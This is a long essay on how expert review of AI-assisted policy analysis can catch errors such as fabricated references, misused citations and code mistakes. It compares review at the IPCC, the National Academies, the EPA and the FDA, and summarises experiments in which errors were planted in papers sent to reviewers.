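# Designing Expert Review That Catches Errors in AI-Assisted Policy Analysis

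## What expert review is for and which errors it faces

A policy analysis sets out evidence, calculations and judgments to inform a public decision. In expert review, specialists who had no part in writing the analysis examine it, usually while it is still a draft. The US Office of Management and Budget, which sets rules for federal agencies, defined peer review in much the same way in a 2005 Federal Register bulletin. Under that bulletin, reviewers criticise the draft and authors revise it, but accountable officials still decide whether to publish or act.

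Suppose a housing ministry asks its analysts whether to extend a rent subsidy from a pilot in two cities to the whole country. Their evidence consists of published evaluations of similar subsidies and the results of the pilot, in which 2,000 low-income households received €150 a month. They calculate that paying the same amount to all 40,000 eligible households in the country would cost €72 million a year. They have to use judgment on questions that no study settles, such as how much of the money landlords will capture by raising rents. Their report ends with a recommendation, such as extending the subsidy for five years.

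Different people see such a report at different stages. An outside statistician may review the plan before the work starts. The bulletin recommends such early consultation because peers can then question the input data and the design of a model before the agency has paid to run it. RAND's *Standards for High-Quality and Objective Research and Analysis* (2022), the quality rules of a US policy research institute, apply at the start of a project, during the work and to the finished product. Most outside experts, though, join once there is a complete draft, and either write separate letters or meet as a panel. Other ministries, interest groups and the public may also comment. The bulletin warns against substituting public comment for peer review, partly because the people who know a field best may not comment.

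An AI-assisted draft is one in which an AI system did some of the searching, summarising, calculating, coding or writing. It can go through the same stages, but its mistakes may look different on the page, and much reviewing practice depends on how mistakes look.

### Four jobs under one name

Jasanoff (2003), who studies science in public policy at Harvard, objected to the proposed bulletin in *Comment on Office of Management and Budget (OMB) Proposed Bulletin* because peer review is a varied set of processes, each suited to its own purpose. Jasanoff pointed out that even journals and grant agencies organise it differently.

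Expert review of a policy analysis can serve at least four purposes. Reviewers may look for errors, such as false statements and wrong sums. They may test the argument by asking whether the conclusions would follow if every fact in the draft were right. They may make sure the draft is balanced, covering the serious views on a contested question. Review may also confer legitimacy, so that tenants, landlords and opposition politicians who dislike the result can still accept that the analysis was fair. Strengers, Meyer and colleagues distinguish this legitimacy from credibility, which depends largely on scientific quality, and note that tactics for promoting one can undermine the other (*Opening up scientific assessments for policy*, 2013).

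A procedure designed for one of these jobs can do another badly. A single statistician who has a week with the housing draft, the data and the code may well find what is wrong with the cost estimate, but hardly anyone outside the ministry will think the report is fairer as a result. If twelve well-known people review the same draft at a public hearing, the landlords' association has less to complain about, but people at a hearing won't check the calculations. Anonymity involves a similar trade-off. Reviewers may speak more freely when nobody can trace a remark to them, but the public may distrust a review when it cannot identify the reviewers. Under the bulletin's compromise, agencies publish the reviewers' names without attributing particular comments to them.

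The bulletin in the Federal Register suggests balancing a panel with reviewers who hold competing views, since their disagreement may sharpen the review. But Jasanoff thought reviewers in adversarial settings were more likely to attack results they disliked than to offer constructive criticism. Either way, reviewers will tend to focus on the contested claims, so a false footnote under a sentence that both sides accept has a good chance of going unnoticed.

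The review criteria of the National Academies, private bodies that advise the US government, are well suited to testing arguments. Reviewers judge whether the evidence and reasoning are sound, even if they disagree with the findings. In a separate statement of principles, the National Academies also ask reviewers to check that the evidence "presented in the report" supports each of its statements. A draft could misreport its evidence and still pass that test, as long as its statements matched the misreported evidence. Neither list of criteria includes opening a cited source.

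Paul Edwards, who served as a lead author for the UN's Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), observes in *Peer Review* (2022) that reviewers, unlike financial auditors, rarely try to replicate or test any part of a study. They rely on what they know and assume that the authors are honest.

Jasanoff thought the audit a poor model for review, because a standard check at the end of the process cannot guarantee the quality of science that is uncertain and politically sensitive. That seems right about arguments and balance, but someone can still audit the references and arithmetic, and it need not be the people who weigh the argument.

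### A classification of errors

Few organisations have written down what a reviewer of a large assessment should look for. Strengers and colleagues found no such criteria for scientific assessments and developed their own when the Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency re-examined part of an IPCC report. They used "error" only for inaccurate statements and references. They used "comment" for other weaknesses, such as a generalisation that the sources do not justify or an expert judgment whose reasoning outsiders cannot follow.

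The classification below divides mistakes in sources and numbers into narrower types because each type requires different materials. All the examples come from the imaginary housing report.

| Error | Example | What a reviewer needs in hand |
|---|---|---|
| **Fabricated reference:** a citation to a work that does not exist | A 2021 article on rent support and evictions, complete with authors, volume and page numbers, that nobody ever wrote | The full reference and a library catalogue or the journal's own index |
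| **Unsupported citation:** a citation to a real work that does not contain what the authors attribute to it | "Rent subsidies reduce family homelessness", with a reference to a real evaluation that measured only late rent payments | The full text of the evaluation, preferably with a page number |
| **Wrong number:** a figure that differs from the one in the source or data, or belongs to something else | "18 per cent of subsidised households moved within a year", when 18 per cent is the figure for the comparison group and the right one is 12 | The pilot's results and a record of which row the authors used |
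| **Calculation or code error:** a mistake in the working that produces a figure | A script drops every household with a blank income field and so counts 40,000 eligible households instead of 52,000 | The data, the code and the means to run it |
| **Invalid inference:** a conclusion that does not follow from the evidence | Rents did not rise during the pilot, so they will not rise nationally | A draft that describes the pilot properly, and knowledge of housing markets |
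| **Omitted evidence:** relevant work that the authors left out | The authors discuss five favourable evaluations and leave out a sixth, which found that landlords raised rents | Wide reading in the field, or a record of the authors' searches and exclusions |
| **Overstated certainty:** a claim firmer than its evidence | "The subsidy will cut evictions by 10 per cent" in the summary, against an estimated range of 0 to 20 per cent in the annex | The summary and the annex side by side, and the analysis behind the range |

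Finding a fabricated reference takes no knowledge of housing, and a librarian may do it faster than an economist. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) distinguishes citations invented wholesale from citations corrupted from real sources, which are harder to check. A catalogue search for a corrupted citation may return a near match, perhaps the right title under different authors, and the reviewer then has to work out which publication the analysts meant and whether any of them read it. Catalogue searches can't detect an unsupported citation, because the work exists. Detecting it requires a source check, which means opening the cited source and comparing it with the claim. Reading the abstract may not be enough, because the evaluation of late payments could easily mention homelessness in its first line as the reason for doing the study.

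The 18 per cent figure would get past a reviewer who only searches the pilot's results for "18", because it is a real result of the pilot. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two errors in papers that AI research agents write: a number with no source, and a number that has a source but belongs to a different experiment, measure or run. It is therefore useful to check which run produced the number. For the housing report, this requires the authors to record the table, group and year behind each figure.

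The error in the cost estimate is harder to catch because the arithmetic on the page is correct. A reviewer with a calculator will confirm that 40,000 households times €150 times 12 months is €72 million. Including the 12,000 missing households raises the annual cost to €93.6 million, which is €21.6 million more. To find the error, someone has to run the script, or at least ask how many rows it discarded.

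Checking for invalid inferences is closer to what expert reviewers do by habit. If the draft includes the fact that both pilot cities had many empty flats, an economist can object from the text alone that results from 2,000 subsidised households in a slack market are weak evidence about 40,000 in a tight one. If the draft omits the empty flats, she needs to know the cities. Overstated certainty is also partly visible in the text, provided the range appears somewhere in the draft. Sometimes it does not, and the 10 per cent reflects a judgment whose grounds the authors never wrote down. Strengers and colleagues add that such an opaque judgment is not necessarily wrong. The reviewer has to ask for the reasoning before she can call it an error.

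When an analysis omits evidence, reviewers have no passage to mark. A range of reviewers helps because each has read different things. Edwards describes the review of IPCC reports as aimed largely at making sure that authors consider all the relevant material and characterise it accurately.

An error's type does not determine how much it matters. The Dutch typology separates inaccuracies that a correction slip can repair from those that require reassessing the issue. A fabricated reference may support a sentence that no conclusion depends on, whereas dropping the households could reverse the recommendation.

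### Detection rates and false alarms

The detection rate and the number of false alarms describe how well a review finds errors. The detection rate is the share of a draft's errors that a reviewer, a group of reviewers or a tool finds. A false alarm is a correct passage that one of them reports as an error. If the housing draft contains 20 errors, and a reviewer reports 15 passages of which 8 are wrong, her detection rate is 8/20, or 40 per cent, and she has raised 7 false alarms.

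Neither figure means much without the other. A reviewer who marked every sentence would catch every false statement but leave the authors to work out which sentences were false. False alarms take up time that authors could have spent fixing real mistakes, and enough of them may lead the authors to dismiss the next report.

An overall rate can also obscure which kinds of error a reviewer misses. Suppose the 8 errors she found were all of the draft's reasoning errors (5 invalid inferences and 3 overstatements), and the 12 she missed were in references, numbers and code. A second economist with the same habits would find almost nothing new, but a research assistant with library access might find several of the 12.

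Computing a detection rate requires knowing how many errors a draft contains, and nobody knows that for a real draft. Researchers therefore run experiments with planted errors, which they deliberately put into a document to measure how many of them reviewers find.

### The loss of surface signs

Reviewers don't have time to check everything, and how a draft reads has helped them choose where to look. Clumsy prose, an odd reference or a visible gap in the reasoning suggests that the author was in a hurry and may have got the facts wrong too. In human work these signs have some value because writing and studying the evidence take up the same limited time, and an analyst who has not read an evaluation tends to be vague about it. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) make a similar argument about research papers in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*. They stress that precise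 writing has been a very imperfect proxy for the care behind the work, and argue that it loses its value as a proxy as producing polished prose comes to take almost no effort.

Suppose the housing draft has 100 passages, of which 10 are wrong, and the reviewer has time to check 20. In a version that an analyst wrote unaided, 20 passages look careless, and 6 of the 10 errors are among them. If she checks those 20 and her checks are sound, her detection rate is 60 per cent. An AI-assisted version has the same 10 errors but even prose throughout, so she cannot use the writing to decide which passages to check. Twenty passages chosen at random will contain 2 of the errors on average, so the same amount of work gives a detection rate of 20 per cent. To get back to 60 per cent, she would have to check 60 passages.

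She now misses plausible errors, which are false or unsupported statements that can be detected only by checking them against something outside the text. The term applies across the seven types of error. The misplaced 18 per cent is a plausible error whoever wrote it, but a summary that contradicts its own annex is not, because a careful reader can catch the contradiction from the draft alone.

Language models are especially prone to plausible errors, though people make them too. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) defines hallucination as output that is fluent and grammatical but inaccurate or unsupported by external evidence. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) divides plausible strings of text into valid ones and errors, so plausibility alone cannot distinguish them. It argues that the objectives used in training would lead a model to produce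 some errors even if its training data contained none. Such errors have appeared in government publications, and Tech Policy Press' *The Next National Security Challenge Is Research Integrity* lists official documents from 2025 and 2026 that relied partly on research that did not exist.

Reviewers' sense of where people usually make mistakes may also be a less reliable guide than it used to be. In mid-2025, the mathematician Terence Tao said that flawed AI proofs often looked perfect on the surface, and that their mistakes, once found, were ones no human would have made (The Decoder, *Math genius Terence Tao says that AI still can't "smell" bad math*). Newer models may make fewer such mistakes, but that does not restore the warning signs reviewers used to rely on. Kusumegi and colleagues worry that reviewers may instead rely on the author's pedigree and institution, which in policy analysis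 would mean trusting a draft because of who issued it.

*Contextuality and Contradictions* (2026), a study of how Wikipedia editors identify AI-generated text, lists traces of machine drafting that include dead links, ISBNs with invalid check digits, leftover placeholder text and stray footnote markers. A reviewer can search for these in a few minutes, and finding one is a good reason to examine the whole draft more closely. A draft without them still needs the usual scrutiny, because an author can delete the markers and placeholders just as quickly without correcting any false statements.

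## How assessment bodies and advisory committees review drafts

The usual way of reviewing a draft depends on who organises the review. An assessment body, such as the IPCC or the National Academies, convenes experts to judge what a body of research shows, then sends their draft to other experts. An advisory committee is a panel that discusses a question from a government agency and gives advice, often by vote. Both kinds of body have written instructions, which show the types of error someone is assigned to find.

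### The IPCC

The IPCC's 195 member governments decide which reports it will produce, and scientists volunteer to write them. *Workshop on Engaging Diverse Knowledge Systems* (Skea, Pichs Madruga and colleagues, 2026) divides the work into ten steps that can take three to four years. Ten to twenty authors write each chapter, starting with a rough version that only the authors review. Outside experts then conduct the first formal review, of the first-order draft. The authors revise it and send a second-order draft to experts and governments at the same time, with a first draft of the Summary for Policymakers. Governments later comment in writing on a revised summary, then meet to approve it line by line.

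The IPCC's rules (2018) allow eight weeks for the expert review, with a minimum of six, and at least eight for the joint review. According to Edwards in *Peer Review*, the organisers turn away only reviewers who show no relevant qualification. Some very active reviewers of the latest volume on physical science had published only blog posts and similar material, but Edwards found that such reviewers occasionally caught significant errors.

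This openness brings in a great many comments. Edwards counts 199,630 on the three main volumes of the sixth assessment, which the IPCC completed in 2023. According to an IPCC announcement, the first draft of a special report on cities drew more than 32,000 comments from 1,365 reviewers in late 2025, an average of about 23 each.

The rules ask reviewers to comment on the accuracy, completeness and balance of the draft "according to their own knowledge and experience". Reviewers of the second cities draft, who had from 8 May to 3 July 2026, got more detailed guidance. The UK government's *IPCC Special Report on Climate Change and Cities Second Order Draft* (2026) relays a request for comments on specific passages, tables or figures, with full references for any literature a reviewer wants to add. Any change to the summary must agree with the chapters. Reviewers should also suggest cuts and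 accept that the draft summarises current knowledge, not "how that knowledge was derived". This is reasonable when space is short, but it leaves out much of what a reviewer would need to find a plausible-looking error.

None of this guidance includes opening cited sources among a reviewer's tasks. The IPCC gives that work to each chapter's authors, who must review the quality and validity of a source before using it. Reviewers can request copies of sources that are not publicly available. In practice, reference checking is one of the tasks of chapter scientists, according to Skea and colleagues. These assistants also help with graphics and text, but the formal procedures don't mention them.

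The sixth assessment had about 60,000 references, more than half of them in the volume on climate impacts. If each source check took 15 minutes, checking one claim per reference would take 15,000 hours, or nearly nine years of full-time work for one person. Split among as many people as reviewed the cities draft, the work would take each of them 11 hours. The scientists who lead each volume are supposed to ensure that reviewers cover all of its content, but a chapter can have many reviewers and still have no one checking its references.

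Authors must answer every comment, either accepting it or explaining why they reject it. Review editors, who are outside the author team, judge whether the authors have dealt properly with the comments. The IPCC appoints two to four for each chapter, and they submit a written report, but the lead authors remain responsible for the text. The IPCC's *Third Lead Author Meeting for the Special Report* records that the review editors for the cities report first joined the authors in January 2026, when the chapter teams were working out their replies to the first review.

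How well this works depends a good deal on the individuals. Edwards' own chapter ran to 100,000 words and drew thousands of comments. One of its three review editors was exceptionally diligent and the other two were less so, which is unsurprising because review editors have other jobs. Timing makes the task harder because the authors keep rewriting during the roughly four months it takes to format the first draft, wait for comments and compile them. They may therefore answer criticism of sentences that no longer exist. Comments also carry the reviewers' names, and Edwards thinks chapter teams may give more weight to comments from senior scientists.

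The IPCC knows about some of these weaknesses. Its paper on revising its procedures (IPCC, 2026) records a complaint that some review editors come from the same institutions or countries as the authors they oversee. It also records a proposal that review editors organise group reviews of particular topics to cope with the growing number of comments. The IPCC reported that governments discussed the revision in March 2026 and postponed it to later sessions.

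The line-by-line approval applies only to the summary. Governments "accept" the chapters as a whole, which in the sixth assessment meant 2,000 to 3,000 pages per volume, and the cover must state that the chapters have not been approved in detail. Approving the summary means it is consistent with the chapters. This is a serious test of whether the summary overstates its evidence, though delegates may also propose wording that suits their own countries. It offers little protection against a false figure in a chapter, because a summary that repeats the figure is still consistent with the chapter. When governments change the summary, the authors may adjust the chapters slightly to match.

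Once a report is final, the IPCC publishes the drafts, the comments and the authors' replies. If an error turns up later, anyone can check whether a reviewer pointed it out and what the authors answered. None of the American procedures described below leaves such a complete record.

The IPCC's next full assessment is behind schedule, partly because of a dispute over review. Some governments want more time to review the reports, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, while many others want them finished before a 2028 stocktake of climate action under the Paris Agreement. Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) reports that governments agreed on 4 December 2026 to fund the work through 2027 but postponed talks on the timeline to a March meeting in Singapore. Robert Vautard, co-chair of the physical science working group, said work could continue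 only "under very difficult conditions".

### The National Academies

Errors in the IPCC's 2007 assessment, including a false date for the disappearance of Himalayan glaciers, led the United Nations and the IPCC to request an outside review of the IPCC's procedures. The InterAcademy Council, an organisation of science academies, conducted the review and published it as *Climate change assessments* (2010). In the preface, Harold Shapiro, who chaired the review, called accountability and transparency "a growing obligation" for climate science. The Council kept its own draft confidential. Twelve experts reviewed it in August 2010, overseen by two monitors, but did not see the final version before its release.

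The US National Academies work in much the same way. A committee writes the report, and the draft goes out for review once all its authors are satisfied with it. Under the National Academies' *Guidelines for the Review of Products*, reviewers receive the complete draft, the committee's assignment and instructions, but not data, code or copies of the sources. According to an older description of the process (National Academies, 2016), the committee gets the comments without the reviewers' names and must respond to them, though it need not agree.

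One or two outside experts, called monitors, act as review editors. They decide whether the revised draft deals adequately with the comments, and may ask for further changes before recommending it to the Academies' Office of Peer Review for sign-off. The committee cannot release the report until the office signs off, so the monitors have more power over the authors than the IPCC's review editors do. A review typically takes 10 to 12 weeks from sending out the draft to sign-off. The study's sponsor cannot suggest changes, whereas the IPCC's member governments comment on the drafts and negotiate the summary.

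Reviewers never see the committee's replies. If an economist writes that a cost figure looks wrong and the committee misunderstands her, she will find out only when the report appears. The Academies publish the reviewers' names but keep their comments permanently confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how many errors a review caught or whether a committee dismissed a correct warning.

Under these criteria, reviewers should check that the argument is sound and that the report acknowledges gaps and uncertainties in the evidence. If a conclusion rests mainly on value judgments or the committee's collective opinion, the report should say so and give reasons. A reviewer who follows these instructions has a good chance of finding overstated certainty and judgments given without reasons.

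References and numbers get no such attention. The Academies tell reviewers that they need not make minor editorial comments, because professionals will edit the text. This leaves reviewers more time for larger questions, but a wrong year or a misspelt author looks like an editorial matter, and it may be the only visible sign of a fabricated reference. An editor can correct the format of such a reference without looking for the article.

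According to the National Academies, original data analysis and modelling may get an additional institutional review. That review would be the natural place to check for calculation errors, though the Academies' statement of principles does not specify what it involves.

### US agencies and the EPA's Science Advisory Board

Federal agencies also produce scientific assessments, and the Office of Management and Budget's 2005 bulletin sets minimum rules for reviewing them. The strictest rules apply to "highly influential" assessments, such as those that could have an impact of more than $500 million in a year. The housing report's cost figure of €93.6 million a year is well below that threshold, but an agency could still classify the report as highly influential for being novel or controversial.

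For these assessments, the agency has to give reviewers enough background on the key studies and models to understand the data, methods and assumptions. It must also answer the reviewers' report in writing and publish both. The agency writes the reviewers' questions, known as the charge, and judges for itself whether its replies are adequate, with no review editor to check them. Under the bulletin, reviewers are expected to consider whether the assessment describes its uncertainties clearly. An agency could ask for source checks in the charge, but the bulletin does not require it to.

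Under the bulletin, agencies can generally presume that the main findings of a National Academies report need no further peer review. This avoids duplicated work, but if the Academies' reviewers never opened a source, the agency is not required to have anyone else open it.

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can send important drafts to its Science Advisory Board, which Congress established in 1978. A panel of outside experts receives the draft and a list of charge questions. For a chemical assessment, the EPA might ask whether it has missed relevant studies or chosen a suitable model. The panel discusses the draft in public, accepts comments from outsiders and writes a single report, which usually takes months to produce.

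The full board then reviews the panel's report before it goes to the head of the EPA. Members check whether the report answers every charge question, is clear, supports its conclusions, and contains any technical errors or omissions. This second review covers the panel's advice, not the EPA's own draft, so whether anyone looks for a wrong number in the draft still depends on the charge questions and on how curious the panel members are. The EPA replies to the advice and can reject it.

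Membership of such bodies has become much less stable. In January 2025 the EPA dismissed everyone on its Science Advisory Board and on a separate committee that advises it on air quality standards. In June the US health secretary removed all 17 members of the committee that votes on vaccine recommendations. Between those dismissals, a May executive order listed "unbiased peer review" among its requirements for federal science. A committee's written review procedure can stay the same while all its members change, so anyone relying on its recent advice should check who sat on it and when.

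### The FDA's voting committees

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines in the United States, can ask an advisory committee about a drug before deciding on it. The members are mostly outside specialists. They receive a briefing document from the company that wants to sell the drug and usually another from FDA staff. The FDA publishes this material shortly before the meeting. Over a day or so, the company and the staff present their cases, members of the public speak, and the committee discusses the FDA's questions. The last question is often whether the drug's benefits outweigh its risks for a particular use. Members vote simultaneously and then explain their votes aloud. The FDA does not have to follow the vote.

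FDA staff check much of the company's analysis before the committee meets, so committee members do not check the calculations themselves. Companies submit data on individual patients, and the agency's statisticians run their own analyses. If the staff's results differ from the company's, the committee can read both versions and ask each side to explain. In a similar arrangement for the housing report, a second team would calculate the cost from the ministry's household records. The economists on the panel would then start with two estimates, €72 million and €93.6 million, and would probably ask about the difference without being prompted.

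In September 2025 George Tidmarsh, then head of the FDA's drug centre, said he wanted to move away from committee meetings on individual drugs. The agency also convened expert panels that year on subjects such as hormone treatment for menopause and antidepressants in pregnancy, but those panels did not vote. Without a committee meeting, FDA staff can still reanalyse the data, but the public can't watch outside experts question the results before the agency decides.

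### Which errors each procedure looks for

| | IPCC | National Academies | Agency review under the 2005 bulletin | EPA Science Advisory Board | FDA advisory committee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who reviews** | Experts who register, later joined by governments | Outside experts, anonymous to the authors | Experts chosen by the agency or a contractor | A panel of outside experts | A committee of mostly outside specialists |
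| **What they receive** | The draft, plus non-public sources on request | The draft, the assignment and instructions | The draft, the charge and background on key studies and models | The draft, charge questions and public comments | Briefing documents from the company and FDA staff |
| **What they are asked** | Is the draft accurate, complete and balanced? | Do evidence and argument support the conclusions? | Scientific questions from the agency | Charge questions from the EPA | Questions from the FDA, often ending in a vote |
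| **Who judges the replies** | Review editors, though authors keep responsibility for the text | One or two monitors, then the Office of Peer Review | The agency | The EPA | Nobody, as the FDA simply takes its decision |
| **What is published** | Drafts, comments and replies | Reviewers' names | The reviewers' report and, for highly influential work, the agency's reply | The board's report and the EPA's reply | Briefing documents, a record of the meeting and the votes |
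| **How long it takes** | Two rounds of about eight weeks, within three to four years | 10 to 12 weeks | No fixed period | Usually months | Usually a day or two of meetings |

If the housing ministry sent its report, with the seven errors described earlier, through each of these procedures, reviewers in all of them would probably catch the invalid inference that rents will stay flat nationally because they did in the pilot. The Academies' reviewers should also notice the promise that evictions "will" fall by 10 per cent, because they have a criterion on uncertainty, and IPCC reviewers should notice it because the summary disagrees with the annex.

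The IPCC would be the most likely to notice the missing sixth evaluation, because it invites hundreds of people to read the draft and asks them to supply references for anything missing. The Academies rely on a much smaller group, and at least one member would have to know of that evaluation. An EPA panel might also find it if the agency had asked about missing studies.

FDA staff could discover that the script dropped 12,000 households, because they would have the data and run their own analysis. Reviewers under the bulletin might be able to do the same if the agency gave them the files. Reviewers at the IPCC and the Academies could not do so with only the standard review packages.

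The remaining errors are the invented article, the real evaluation that contains nothing about homelessness, and the 18 per cent figure that belongs to the comparison group. The general instructions in these procedures do not tell outside reviewers to look up sources. The IPCC's request for comments on accuracy covers all three errors in principle. But a reviewer working from her own knowledge will notice the misused evaluation only if she remembers what it measured, and an unfamiliar title is only weak evidence that an article doesn't exist, since even specialists have not read everything in their field. Some reviewers will look up a few references anyway, but these procedures do not have them record which ones, so the organiser cannot tell whether three people checked a reference or nobody did.

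Cochrane, an international organisation that publishes systematic reviews of health research, does some of this checking earlier. Its standards require at least two people to extract the outcome data from each included study independently, and the authors must then resolve any differences. If the housing analysts had worked this way, one might have copied 18 per cent from the pilot's results and the other 12, and they would have had to check the table again before any reviewer saw the draft. The requirement covers only the studies whose results go into the review, not every work the authors cite in the introduction or discussion.

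## What reviewers find when errors are planted

Most of the experiments with planted errors come from medical journals, where editors send a doctored research paper to their own reviewers.

Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, planted nine major and five minor errors of method in each of three papers. Over the course of the study, they sent all three papers to each of 607 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a general medical journal. The reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors (29 per cent) in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. They found a smaller share of the minor errors, about one in five, according to Houghton (2022), in *Keep calm and carry on*.

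The reviewers also varied widely in how many major errors they found. Houghton reports a standard deviation of 1.9 around the average of 2.58, so it was common for one reviewer to find four and another to find one. An organiser who receives a single review can't tell whether that reviewer found many of the errors or few.

Baxt and colleagues (1998) got a similar result at another journal, *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, with an invented trial of a migraine treatment. They planted ten major errors, and about 200 reviewers found roughly a third of them. Sixty-eight per cent of the reviewers failed to notice that the paper's results did not support its conclusions.

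That last figure is worrying because the invalid inference about rents looked like the one error in the housing report that reviewers would catch under every procedure. A panel may still catch it, since only one member has to notice, but a ministry that relies on one economist is taking a bigger risk than it probably realises.

### What a low count means

Reviewers who recommended rejecting a paper reported more of its errors. In the experiment by Baxt and colleagues, they found 39 per cent of the major errors, compared with 30 per cent for those who asked for revisions and 17 per cent for the few who recommended acceptance. The *BMJ* reviewers showed the same pattern. They most often caught biased randomisation, a flaw in how the trial assigned patients to treatments. More than 60 per cent of the reviewers who rejected a paper reported it, compared with less than 40 per cent of the others.

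Some of this is circular, since finding a serious error is a good reason to reject a paper. The counts can also understate how many errors a reviewer could find. Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care at Oxford, once unwittingly reviewed a paper with eight planted errors for a *BMJ* experiment. In a letter to *Times Higher Education*, she recalled telling the journal that the paper had several fatal flaws, listing three of them, and offering to look more closely if the editors wanted a fuller report. They never asked, so her count could be three at most, even if she would have found more.

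It is hard to say how far this lowers the averages. It can't explain the results for reviewers who recommended acceptance, since they had no reason to stop early and still reported the fewest errors. But the published rates count only the errors that reviewers wrote down, and some of those who recommended rejection had surely seen more. Reviewers of a policy analysis are usually in a different position, because a ministry that has commissioned a report will probably publish it in some form. They have less reason to stop at three errors if the instructions tell them this and ask for every error, even when the first one looks fatal.

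The headline figures also leave out false alarms, so a reviewer who lists the most objections may score higher than one whose comments an author would find most useful.

Schroter and colleagues warn editors that reviewers may miss errors, particularly in the context of a study. In a policy report, the nearest equivalent of that context is probably the opening account of earlier research. It contains many of the citations, and reviewers may hurry through it to reach the new results.

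### Contradictions in plain view

A reviewer might miss an error of method because she doesn't know the method. In *Difficulty in detecting discrepancies in a clinical trial report*, Cole, Shun-Shin and colleagues (2015) mostly ruled out that explanation by studying discrepancies, which they define as two statements or results that cannot both be true. They used a published paper that already contained dozens of discrepancies instead of planting their own. The paper reported on a stem cell treatment for heart failure, and it had passed peer review and then a second statistical review after critics complained.

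A reader needed only arithmetic to find many of the discrepancies. In a group of 200 patients, each person is half a per cent, so the paper's figure of 18.1 per cent was impossible. Elsewhere, a measurement fell from 1,546 to 1,539, but the table gave the change as −29.3 instead of −7. These are not plausible errors, since they can be detected from the paper alone.

The researchers asked 260 people in seven countries, from medical students to professors, to look for discrepancies in the tables and figures, which contained 39. The average reader found fewer than two, a detection rate of 4.7 per cent, and 62 per cent of readers found none. The easiest to spot was a difference between the two groups of patients before treatment began, and 82 per cent of readers missed it.

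The readers did far better as a group. The most successful reader found 26 discrepancies, and together the readers found two that Cole and colleagues had missed in their own long analysis of the paper. But none of the 260 readers noticed that the figures implied a patient had scored −24.8 on a heart failure scale that has no negative values. Adding readers helps most with errors that at least a few people can see.

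Half the readers were students, and the typical reader spent about 20 minutes on the task, so 4.7 per cent is not a good estimate of what a paid expert would find in a week. But even readers who had published research and spent at least that long on the paper found only 11.5 per cent of the discrepancies.

The readers' own accounts may explain more. Although they had been told to look for discrepancies, many said they had been thinking about the paper's conclusions or comparing the two groups of patients, as researchers normally do when they read. Only 30 per cent described searching both main tables for contradictions. If the housing ministry wants a reviewer to confirm that every percentage in the annex is possible, asking her to "check the tables" may not be enough, but it could ask for the recalculated figures.

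Tedious checks for discrepancies can be useful beyond the individual corrections. *Frequency of discrepancies in retracted clinical trial reports versus unretracted reports* found discrepancies significantly more often in the retracted reports. Many sound papers have them too, so a few wrong percentages don't discredit an analysis, but they are a reason to ask for the data.

### Training, anonymity and signatures

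The *BMJ* study was a trial of reviewer training, the obvious response to low detection rates. One group of reviewers attended a workshop, another worked through a self-taught package, and a third got no training. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004) had published the trial's main results earlier in *Effects of training on quality of peer review*.

On the next paper, the trained groups found 3.14 and 2.96 of the nine major errors, about one more than the untrained group's 2.13. Six months later, the benefit of training was no longer apparent. Trained reviewers were also more likely to recommend rejection, so it is unclear whether the courses taught people to find errors or to be stricter.

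*Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, a meta-analysis, combined four trials of training, mentoring and feedback with 616 reviewers. It found no effect on the quality of their reports, though results varied considerably between trials and the estimate is imprecise. Report quality is also a broader measure than the number of errors reviewers find. Longer training may still help, but a half-day course each spring will probably do little for a ministry's reviews in the autumn. If a short course works at all, it is best given when the draft goes out, with examples of the errors reviewers should look for in that draft.

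Another idea is to change what reviewers and authors know about each other. For *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers* (1998), Godlee, Gale and Martyn sent a modified paper with eight planted weaknesses to 420 reviewers. They hid the authors' identities from some reviewers and asked some to sign their reports. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two weaknesses. The group averages ranged from 1.7 to 2.1, with no significant difference between them. Reviewers who did not know who wrote the paper were less likely to reject it.

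This simplifies one of the trade-offs described at the start. An organiser choosing between named and anonymous reviewers can weigh candour against public trust without worrying much that either choice will lead reviewers to miss more errors. I am less sure of this for a politically charged report, where a reviewer who signs may have more to fear than a medical referee does.

### Expected results get less scrutiny

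Reviewers also look less hard at results they expect or like. *Positive-outcome bias in peer review*, a summary by the European Association of Science Editors, describes an experiment in which Emerson and colleagues (2010) sent reviewers for two orthopaedic journals one of two versions of a trial report. The versions were identical except that the treatment worked in one and made no difference in the other. The 210 reviewers who replied found an average of 0.85 planted errors in the no-difference version and 0.41 in the positive one. They also gave the positive version higher marks for its methods, although the methods sections were the same.

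Something similar may happen before a draft reaches a reviewer. Ferman and Finamor (2025), in *There must be an error here! Experimental evidence on coding errors' biases*, built an experiment into the World Bank's recruitment of research staff, which makes it the closest of these studies to policy analysis. Candidates had to estimate the effect of a teaching programme from a dataset that used 99 for missing test scores, as documented in the data dictionary. Anyone who forgot to remove the 99s got a wrong answer, which was randomly assigned to look at first either like a success, as earlier studies of such programmes would suggest, or like a surprising failure.

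The real effect in the data was about zero. With the 99s left in, the programme appeared to raise scores by 0.15 standard deviations or lower them by 0.16, enough to make a ministry expand or scrap it. Among candidates who had shown they could run a regression, only 7.8 per cent noticed the problem when the wrong answer looked like a success. When the answer was surprising, the share who noticed was about 1.4 percentage points higher, a relative increase of 18 per cent.

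The difference is small and only borderline statistically significant, and the comparison Ferman and Finamor had planned in advance was too imprecise to show it on its own. There is much stronger evidence that the baseline detection rate was low, as more than nine in ten competent applicants, with a job at stake, missed an error that the documentation warned them about. Candidates with better coding scores noticed it more often, but there was no sign that the result swayed them any less.

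The housing ministry's cost estimate has the same structure. The script drops households, which makes the subsidy look cheaper, and officials who favour the subsidy have little reason to query a low figure. If the script had counted some households twice and raised the estimate, they would probably have asked someone to check it. Reviewers could examine the data and method before seeing the result as a precaution, though neither experiment tested this.

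### Checking what an AI system wrote

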